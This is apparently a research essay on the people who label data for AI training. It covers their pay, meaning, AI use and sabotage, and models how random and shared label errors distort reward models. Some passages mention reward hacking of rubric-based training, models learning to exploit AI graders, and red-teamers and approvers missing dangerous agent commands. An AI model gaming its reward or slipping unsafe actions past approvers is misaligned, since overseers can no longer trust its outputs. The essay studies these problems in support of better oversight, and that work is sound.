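A smaller finding may be more relevant to labeling. Readers in the AI group were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember which character said a particular line, although they spent almost as long reading. They may have read less attentively, which neither reading time nor willingness to pay would reveal. Abel and Johnson mention this only in a footnote, and one memory question is weak evidence. Still, a labeler who reads two long answers inattentively could easily miss the one sentence that makes an answer wrong.

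AI labels don't always lower people's ratings. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) found no difference in average ratings among 254 people who read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label. With only about 85 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one for slogans. Readers thought the AI-labeled stories had taken far less time to write, and people who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more.

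### Copying AI text and improving it

Some feedback workers build on AI output as well as judging it, as experts do when they refine a rubric that a model has drafted. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment on writing with AI that Lee, Yin and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The 269 participants, who worked in fields such as management and communications, completed a writing task typical of their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some wrote a draft and then used AI to improve it, and some copied what the AI produced. Everyone then did another task without AI.

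People who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote by themselves. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it unaided. Their sense of meaning and confidence were still lower after the unaided task. People who drafted first and used AI afterwards answered similarly to people who hadn't used it.

Writing first seems to protect people's sense that the work is their own. This comparison doesn't cover experts who correct an AI draft, because they see the AI's text first but still have to think. Nikolova and colleagues describe three small studies by Zhang and Amos that come closer to this case. Participants imagined having creative jobs and thought that correcting an AI's output would be less meaningful than doing the whole job themselves, largely because they would have less autonomy and use their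 skills less. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) also found that using AI reduced meaning and ownership among 408 participants, but less so among those who were satisfied with their jobs.

Lee and colleagues reported how people felt, not how well they performed, so their results don't show that the copiers tried less hard on the unaided task. The feelings also didn't all change in the same direction. Copiers enjoyed the first task more than people who wrote by themselves and were more satisfied with the result, with gains of up to 29%. Once they had to write unaided, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written by themselves throughout. The experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the lasting losses were observed over just one more writing task.

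## What is known about the people who train AI models today?

The people who train today's AI models have several reasons to doubt that their work matters, and a few admit to doing it carelessly or dishonestly. But most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which record what workers think of the job but don't measure how accurately they do it. Their doubts also tend to occur alongside falling pay, shorter time limits and the fear of losing the work.

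### From drawing boxes to writing rubrics

A few years ago, a typical job was labeling images. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labeled pictures and video for the car industry, for example by drawing boxes around objects. They were full-time employees, and many were engineering graduates who saw the job as a way into fields like self-driving cars, though it rarely led there. Contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average, and once annotators could meet their daily target, the company raised it.

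Chatbots created a demand for people to judge text. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, describes a 2022 Anthropic project. Anthropic hired mainly American workers from Mechanical Turk and picked the most prolific, but the survey quotes the company's researchers as saying that they did not filter workers by direct measures of label quality.

People still do this kind of work. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

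Other jobs now take hours per task and require professional experience. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. A Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), appeared in October. Some workers write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some write ideal answers. Others invent "stumpers", requests that a model can't yet handle. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a company and produce a hundred or more documents. Another team then uses them to set problems for a model.

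Dzieza attributes the change to the limits of what a computer can check. A computer can test whether code runs, so models can learn programming by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write tests for them.

The older work also continues. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told the news agency AFP that he had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025).

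### Who likes the work?

Some workers find the job interesting, at least at first. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who goes by Katya, lost her work in content marketing to AI and then joined Mercor, which hires contractors and sells training data to AI developers. Her first project was to write questions, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed working with the model, thought the pay was good, and felt as if she had a real job again. Chris, a television writer, also found his first few projects pleasant and well paid.

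Others are attracted by the flexibility. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, rates chatbot replies in half-hour blocks for $17 to $20 an hour, and told Nieman Lab that the income was "incredibly helpful". Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many workers embrace AI training as a way to stay relevant.

Pay varies widely. Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms from her home in Colombia, earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, gives rates of $20 to $185 an hour at Mercor. Its competitor Surge AI offers up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

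A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income, because the hours are uncertain. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times report that also ran in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of roughly $133 each per day, or about three hours' work at $45 an hour.

Conditions look worse in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, who also interviewed 15 people in depth. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns about $11.75 an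 hour.

Neither the happy workers nor the unhappy ones are a random sample. A union's survey probably attracts people with complaints, while a company that sells human expertise has an incentive to feature contented experts.

### An unknown client

Many workers don't know whose model they are training. Mercor's managers call the customer "the client" and give projects code names. Workers who learn the client's identity are forbidden to tell anyone, including their colleagues. Some are so afraid of breaking this rule by accident that they invent code names for the code names, such as "Poe" for a project called Raven.

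The purpose of the work can be just as unclear. Ernest, a former online tutor, listens to recorded conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marks when each speaker starts and stops, to the millisecond. He can only guess that this will help an AI hold more natural conversations.

This secrecy may do less damage than one would expect. These workers know they are helping to improve an AI model, which is enough to give the work a purpose in Ariely and colleagues' sense. They resemble Chandler and Kapelner's no-context group, who did less work than people who knew the purpose but were not clearly less accurate. Katya liked her first project without knowing who the client was or what the data was for. Workers on Project Lily can see that they are reading ChatGPT conversations.

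### Work that disappears

When an employer doesn't respond, workers' sense of recognition suffers more than their sense of purpose. Fuentes told AFP that labelers contribute to technological progress, but also said, "We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist." In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta expressed a similar sense of being needed: "AI would be the car and humans would be the fuel".

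Other people often review the work. Katya's tasks went to other workers for review, unlike the letter sheets in Ariely's experiment, which nobody read. But a review gives recognition only if the worker hears about it, and sometimes the company withholds the reasons for a judgment. Reviewers on OpenAI projects have instructions not to tell workers why they suspect them of using AI, because this would make cheating easier to hide. This makes sense for catching cheats, but it also means that a wrongly suspected worker can't learn what went wrong.

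Companies also pause or cancel whole projects. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Mimi, a screenwriter, was told for five weeks that a project was about to resume. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor cancelled thousands of contracts and then restarted the work at much lower pay, which one worker called "demoralizing".

A cancelled AI project might make people try less hard on the next one, as in Chadi and colleagues' experiment. But the workers don't necessarily conclude that their work was wasted, since the client may already have the data it wanted. For Katya, the cancellation was mainly a financial shock. She had been saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment, and suddenly had no income again.

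### Training a replacement

In the union's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. An Emmy-winning documentary director told Mimi that it felt like being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Futurism, Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, said she jokes to friends that she is training AI to take her job someday.

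Raters' fear of being replaced by automation sometimes has a factual basis. GlobalLogic, a contractor that rated AI answers for Google, dismissed more than 200 people in 2025. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* cites internal documents seen by WIRED that suggest the raters were helping to train an automatic rating system.

A worker who expects the AI to take her job thinks the work has a purpose and dislikes that purpose, which is a different problem from finding the work pointless. In the effort model from the first section, e = w k + v p, her concern for the result (v) is negative if she would rather the project failed.

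Suppose w is 1, k is 0.5 and v is −0.4. If the worker thinks there is an even chance that anyone will use her labels (p = 0.5), her best effort is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If her employer convinces her that the labels are certain to be used (p = 1), it falls to 0.1, so telling people how important their work is would reduce their effort in this case. If p is 0.5 and nobody checks the work, the best effort is −0.2, which one can interpret as effort spent making the data worse.

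The survey doesn't show how many workers feel this way, because workers can expect to be replaced without wanting the project to fail. Chris was certain AI had taken his old job, since the production company now used ChatGPT to draft new episodes. Yet he worked extra hours without pay to keep his place at Mercor.

### The dismissals of September 2026

Reports that people training ChatGPT were fired for using AI come from one article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, and obtained internal documents. Two of the three contractors said that people had been fired for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

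Later coverage made the story sound bigger. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) came out a day after 404 Media's report and relies on it for its account of the dismissals. It states that OpenAI let the contractors go, and a picture caption adds that this is happening "en masse". In 404 Media's report, the companies that recruit contractors for OpenAI do the firing, and no total is given. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor confirmed that it removes anyone it finds using AI to complete a task.

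The contractor with the termination letter gave the most direct account of a link between meaning and conduct. They said they had felt "no joy in the work" and no sense of contributing to society, and had used AI because they needed "a little boost". But someone who has just lost a job for cheating has an obvious reason to criticize it. It is also unclear from the story whether they would have behaved differently on a project they believed in.

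Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who has trained models for several companies. This person admitted that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately choose the worst answer to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at the start, and they weren't sure their choices made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too.

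Random clicking is the lack of effort that the earlier experiments would lead us to expect from someone who sees no point in a task. But this contractor also sometimes sabotages the work by picking the worst answer, which takes about as much reading as finding the best one. One anonymous person can't show how common either behaviour is.

### How many annotators use AI?

Recent measurements cover people who do paid tasks for researchers, not the contractors who train commercial models. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts. That estimate is now mostly of historical interest, and newer estimates range from almost no workers to almost all of them.

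In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans to answer surveys about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. The table shows the four groups that could copy and paste.

| Platform and survey | People | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
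| Prolific, 5 minutes, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The 8% represents only four people, and a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may also be misleading, because about two fifths of those participants had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been working together, or a few people may have been running many accounts. (The Mechanical Turk labeling experiments described earlier took place before ChatGPT existed, so they don't have this problem.)

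People suspected of using AI also did worse on a simple reading question, which 67% answered correctly compared with 91% of the others. Current AI models get this question right, so those who got it wrong probably answered it themselves without paying attention. But 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is largely between two platforms and may not mean that people who use AI are more careless elsewhere.

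Suspected AI users also didn't finish faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not significant. Reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very fast work as a sign of AI use, but a worker who pastes questions into a chatbot and waits for the answers could easily pass that test.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had paid crowdworkers for written answers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed AI-generated responses. The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed AI text, not the share of workers who used it. A researcher who caught one worker counts the same as one who caught half the sample, and a researcher who never looked for AI text counts as not having seen any.

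All of these methods depend on written text. A person who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice leaves no text to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that, in annotation in general, a choice between labels doesn't contain enough information for software that recognises AI writing. AI use is therefore hardest to detect in the simplest kind of feedback work, and the known dismissals may mainly involve workers who had to write something.

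Such shortcuts could affect the trained model as well as the employer's budget, because the labels would reflect another model's preferences instead of a person's.

### When people know that an AI will learn from them

Experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool give some reason to think that training an AI can make people choose more carefully, at least when they have a stake in what it learns. As described earlier, participants were more willing to reject unfair offers, and this effect appeared consistently across the five experiments in their 2024 paper. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences.

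These participants gave up some money to influence how the machine would behave, so they didn't treat training it as pointless. The contractor who sabotages training data is also trying to influence an AI, but in the opposite direction. Knowing that a choice will train a model seems to give people a reason to act on their opinion of that model, whatever the opinion is.

However, the experiments don't show whether people would read two long answers more carefully for the same reason. Rejecting an unfair offer takes no more effort than accepting it. The participants also understood exactly what the AI would learn from them, while Ernest doesn't know this about his conversations. The experiments were also short, while a contractor may work for months.

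### Is meaning the problem, or the deadline?

Katya's experience shows how hard it is to separate the effects of secrecy from those of pay and workload. Her third project at Mercor was nearly identical to the first, which she had enjoyed, and the client was just as anonymous. But she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. If she worked less carefully on the third project, the pay and workload would be more obvious explanations than the secrecy. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and lower pay as projects went on.

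Time pressure can also lead directly to AI use. The time limit for one retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the software that tracked her working time, and asked chatbots to help her write requests that they would fail to answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and had it reworded if it did. She was still trying to produce a usable task, but she no longer had time to do it herself.

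Chris dealt with the same pressure by working more. He turned off the tracker, Insightful, while he read instructions, and kept working without pay when he ran over the limit. Insightful monitors everything contractors do on their computers, and Mercor may deduct time classified as unproductive. But because workers can switch the tracker off, the recorded time may be too low for someone like Chris, who hides some of his work. If managers use such records to set new limits, they will conclude that the tasks take less time than they do.

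Some workers may produce bad labels even when they try hard. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to complete the task accurately. These figures are the workers' opinions, and nobody compared their labels with correct ones.

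The way researchers and journalists find workers is another problem. Cox's articles include an appeal for AI trainers to get in touch, and most of Dzieza's sources wanted pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People who take that risk may be unhappier than their colleagues. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of Kenyan data workers, conducted through a workers' collective's messaging channel, which probably also overrepresents unhappy workers. The survey covered working conditions, graphic content and links to large technology companies, but not the accuracy of the work.

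The companies that employ these workers could find out much more. Their reviewers already check the work, and they know when each project was cancelled, so they could compare the same people's error rates before and after a cancellation. Because a cancellation also takes away income, they would need to pay some of the workers for the lost hours. If those workers' error rates rose as much on their next project as everyone else's, lost income would be an unlikely explanation, and a loss of meaning a more likely one.

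## What does careless labeling do to a trained model?

Labels that people pick at random mostly dilute what a model learns, so the developer needs more labels. A shortcut that many labelers share, such as always choosing the longer answer, does more damage because it can teach the model a preference that most people don't hold. Experiments that add errors to training data broadly support this, though the amount of random error a model can tolerate varies a lot between them.

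### What coin flips cost

The Bradley–Terry formula from the first section turns the gap between two answers' scores into P, the chance that a person prefers answer A. Solving it for the gap shows what a developer infers from people's choices:

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose careful people prefer A with probability p, but a share s of the labels are coin flips. Half of the coin flips favour A, so the share of all labels that favour A is

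(1 − s) p + s/2

Suppose careful labelers prefer one response to another 75% of the time, and a share s of all labels are coin flips. If s is 0.2, the better-liked response wins 70% of the labels, and the inferred gap between the two responses falls from 1.10 to 0.85 in log-odds, or by 23%. The developer also needs more labels to tell the preference from chance, because 70% is closer to an even split. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − s)², which is about 1.6 here. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the developer needs about 47 labels on this pair instead of 29. If half the labels are coin flips, the developer needs about four times as many labels as with none.

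Labels chosen at random don't change which answer scores higher, but they shrink some gaps between reward scores more than others. If a fifth of the labels are random, no answer can win more than 90% of all labels, so when 99% of careful people prefer A, the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The reward model therefore understates how bad the clearly bad answers are.

Developers have allowed for this from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons of short video clips to train software to play Atari games. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which is the formula above with s = 0.1. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer error-free labels. If random answers caused all of that loss, they would make up about 23% of the labels, but inconsistency between contractors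 and their uneven pace may also have contributed.

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can correct for the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive such a correction in *Provably Robust DPO* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The correction removes the distortion on average but can't recover the lost information, so the developer still needs more labels.

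### What a shared shortcut does

Suppose that 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but a fifth of raters always pick the longer one. The shorter answer wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the labels, so the longer one ranks higher. If that fifth had picked at random, the shorter answer would still have ranked first, with 58%.

The ranking flips once (1 − s) p falls below one half. If p is 0.6, this happens when just over a sixth of the raters take the shortcut, while if p is 0.9, it takes 44% of them. Shared shortcuts therefore do the most harm where people's preferences are fairly evenly split.

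Developers often ask several people to compare each pair of answers and use the majority's choice. The table shows the chance that a majority of randomly chosen raters prefers the shorter answer.

| Votes per pair | All careful | A fifth flip coins | A fifth pick the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| 101 | 98% | 95% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

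Random votes cancel out, but votes based on a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer, all go the same way, so collecting more of them only makes the wrong result more certain. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either, since two people who use the same shortcut agree every time. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three judgments that agree most could keep three shortcut votes and drop the careful ones.

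Training can then enlarge the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace how a small shift in labels reaches the finished model. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, then ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/λ). Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the short and the long answer, and λ is 0.1:

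| Raters | Gap in favour of the shorter answer | Chance that the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.41 | 98% |
| A fifth flip coins | 0.32 | 96% |
| A fifth pick the longer | −0.08 | 31% |

The value of λ is only an example, and a stronger penalty would make these figures less extreme. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressed raters may share a bias toward comforting answers, but they have not measured this and offer it as a hypothesis to test.

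### When raters ask the same chatbot

Raters can also make the same errors without sharing a bias. Suppose three people judge each pair and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if two of them copy their answers from the same chatbot, and the chatbot is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, because the two copied votes always match and outvote the third person.

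In general, n raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Using a variety of good chatbots would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' mistakes coincide more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

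Nobody has measured the correlation between preference labelers' judgments, and estimates of how many annotators use AI range from almost none to almost all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### How much random error can a model take?

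Experimenters usually add random error by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. A coin flip is wrong only half the time, so swapping the answers in 20% of pairs is like labeling 40% of them by coin flip.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models on three datasets and tested them all on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. The table shows how often the models preferred the right answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

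| Training data | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |

The same amount of error caused a drop of 23 percentage points with Skywork-Reward but only 2 with HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic released. This may be because Skywork-Reward is carefully selected, while HH-RLHF already contains many doubtful labels.

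*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found much more tolerance for random labels with graded ratings. The model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of the labels were random, close to the score with no added noise, and 75.7% when half were. Graded ratings contain more information than a choice between two answers, which may explain part of the difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found that learning followed the same overall trend when a third of 300,000 labels differed from the error-free ones. It suggests that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out.

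The effect on the final chatbot varies just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained one chatbot with a clean reward model and another with a reward model trained with 30% of the labels swapped. Their win rates were 74.3% and 48.7%. When they used DPO instead, swapping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate by only 1.5 to 2.5 points.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, found a larger loss with SimPO, a method similar to DPO. Before preference training, the model scored 17.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. Training raised the score to 32.1 with the original labels but only to 25.1 with 20% of them swapped, so the swapped labels removed nearly half the gain.

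A developer might not notice such a loss from the reward model's accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF. With 10% swapped, the share expected to be wrong when 20% are coin flips, as in the example above, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy but reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

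Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each question. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, although their scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 8 even if the scores are meaningless, so the rise is less alarming than it seems.

Random errors also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Careless labels might therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut even if no labeler uses it, because they weaken the evidence for everything else.

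Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The first result probably overstates the harm from inattention on close calls, because Wu reversed all of these labels and a careless person would get about half of them right.

### How much does a shared bias grow?

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested the effect of a shared bias by deliberately introducing one. They signed each chatbot answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the answers, with four votes per pair. On average, their bias would lead them to pick the answer with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time when two answers were equally good. Ordinary DPO raised the model's use of this kind of name from half the time to 96%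 of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues also used about 31,000 real judgments by 227 people, and DPO made the model's answers longer. Their remedy adds rater k's bias θₖ toward a named feature, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + θₖ d)))

Here d is 1 if only answer A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. This removed 81 to 95% of the planted shift and about half of the lengthening.

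The correction can measure how biased each rater is compared with the others, but not how biased they are on average. If all the raters favour long answers equally, their votes look exactly as they would if long answers really were better. Someone therefore has to decide how often the model should show the feature, because that can't be worked out from the votes.

Length shows how hard this decision can be. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of human labels in two datasets. If length were unrelated to quality, only 14% of raters would need to pick the longer answer every time to produce that figure. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer. Correcting for length can therefore backfire. *Reward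 Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people did favour the longer response.

Methods designed to handle random labeling errors may also fail when the errors follow a pattern. Cho and colleagues swapped labels based on length, so that shorter answers were marked as better. Once they had swapped 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO, which is designed to tolerate noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO.

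*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same problem in answers that agree with the user. It conjectures that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also labels the answers. If so, Project Lily has an advantage, because its contractors judge other people's conversations.

### Which kind of error do real labelers make?

Real datasets probably contain both random and systematic errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If those labels were all wrong at random, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the dataset's labels. Zhang and colleagues' standard model matched 68% on the dataset's own test pairs. Either the estimate is too high, or much of the noise follows patterns that a model can learn. Some of the noise may also be honest disagreement.

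*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels in two datasets of robot-hand movements contradicted the task's official reward 55% and 60% of the time. Coin flips would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the people who gave these labels were probably judging something other than what the reward measured.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the more inconsistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

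Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency leans in one direction, but random clicking could produce the same pattern. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so they lower the average when careful people tend to rate the prompts above 50. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is a reason to doubt that inattention explains everything. Either way, random answers are more harmful on a rating scale than in a comparison, where they favour neither answer.

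### One rubric, thousands of answers

A careless criterion in a rubric acts more like a consistent bias than random noise. Suppose that one of 30 equally weighted criteria rewards an unnecessary disclaimer. Adding the disclaimer raises the reward by only 0.033, but the grader gives this bonus every time, so it never averages out. Whenever two answers tie on the other 29 criteria, the one with the disclaimer scores higher.

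*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar flaw on a larger scale. In the rubrics it examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding something. Training greatly improved results on the first kind of criterion, while results on the second stayed flat or got worse. A model can meet many of the inclusion criteria by listing relevant facts, even if it gets them wrong. A hurried writer might well produce a rubric like this, since it's easier to list what a good answer mentions than to anticipate mistakes, but the imbalance doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

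Wrong answer keys cause a related problem in training where a computer checks the model's answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error in this kind of training, and error rates of 20 to 30% were enough to measurably reduce performance.

Automation can therefore make one person's judgment more important while making it feel less important. An expert who edits an AI-drafted rubric for another AI to apply may reasonably feel like a minor part of the process. In the effort model, this lowers p, the worker's estimate of the chance that anyone uses the work. No experiment has tested whether rubric writers feel this way or work less carefully as a result.

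### Can AI feedback replace careless people?

If human labels are unreliable, an AI developer could use AI feedback instead. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives some of the best evidence that this can work. AI models wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, and the trained models improved on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because the questions have fixed answers, so a model can't do well just by giving answers that an AI grader scores highly.

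If people label carelessly enough, an AI judge can also be more accurate than a majority vote among several of them. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of pairs, while each person is wrong on 25% at random. A majority of five people is still wrong slightly more often than the AI, and it takes seven people to do better. But asking the AI again won't remove its mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

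In an experiment by Wu, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then had to justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time, and their justifications looked like any others, so a sensible-sounding reason is poor evidence of a careful label. Wu's results for AI judges were mixed. When told that they had made the opposite choice, nine of 15 models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time.

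The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models could look back at their earlier choice and reasoning and the people could not. When Wu had the models state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Models also tended to adopt the other answer when the experimenter argued for it, at a median rate of 91%. That matters less for automated grading, where usually nobody argues with the judge.

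Adding a second AI grader is a weak safeguard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI grader and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. Shared errors can be hard to notice because models that make the same error consistently never contradict each other or themselves (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

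AI feedback still depends on some careful human work. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, AI-written rubrics were more accurate when the AI worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose how to combine the votes of several AI judges.

Careless labels are a poor basis for checking an AI grader. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, a grader that is right 95% of the time will agree with only 86% of them. If the labelers secretly asked the same AI model, agreement could be close to perfect no matter how often that model was wrong.

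## What does lower effort do to red-teaming and to human approval of AI actions?

Red-teamers and approvers who pay less attention miss more failures, and their results look just like those of careful workers. Approvers already miss many failures. In one large experiment, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to propose. But people miss failures for several reasons besides low motivation, and the closest test of whether meaning matters involved people looking at mammograms rather than overseeing AI.

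### A lazy search looks like a clean result

Red-teamers and people who approve AI actions both search for rare failures. A red-teamer tries many requests on a model that handles most of them safely, and an approver reads many commands that are nearly all harmless. If a red-teamer finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor. Another labeler can contradict a careless preference label, but a missed failure goes unnoticed until it causes harm.

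In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone found about 84% of the critical defects, and those working after the robot found 66%. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a particular serious flaw. If red-teamers who would find it 84% of the time report nothing, the chance that the flaw exists drops to 14%. If they would find it only 66% of the time, the chance drops to 25%, and if they never really looked, it is still 50%. A developer who doesn't know how hard the red-teamers tried can't tell which figure applies.

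### What a machine screen adds

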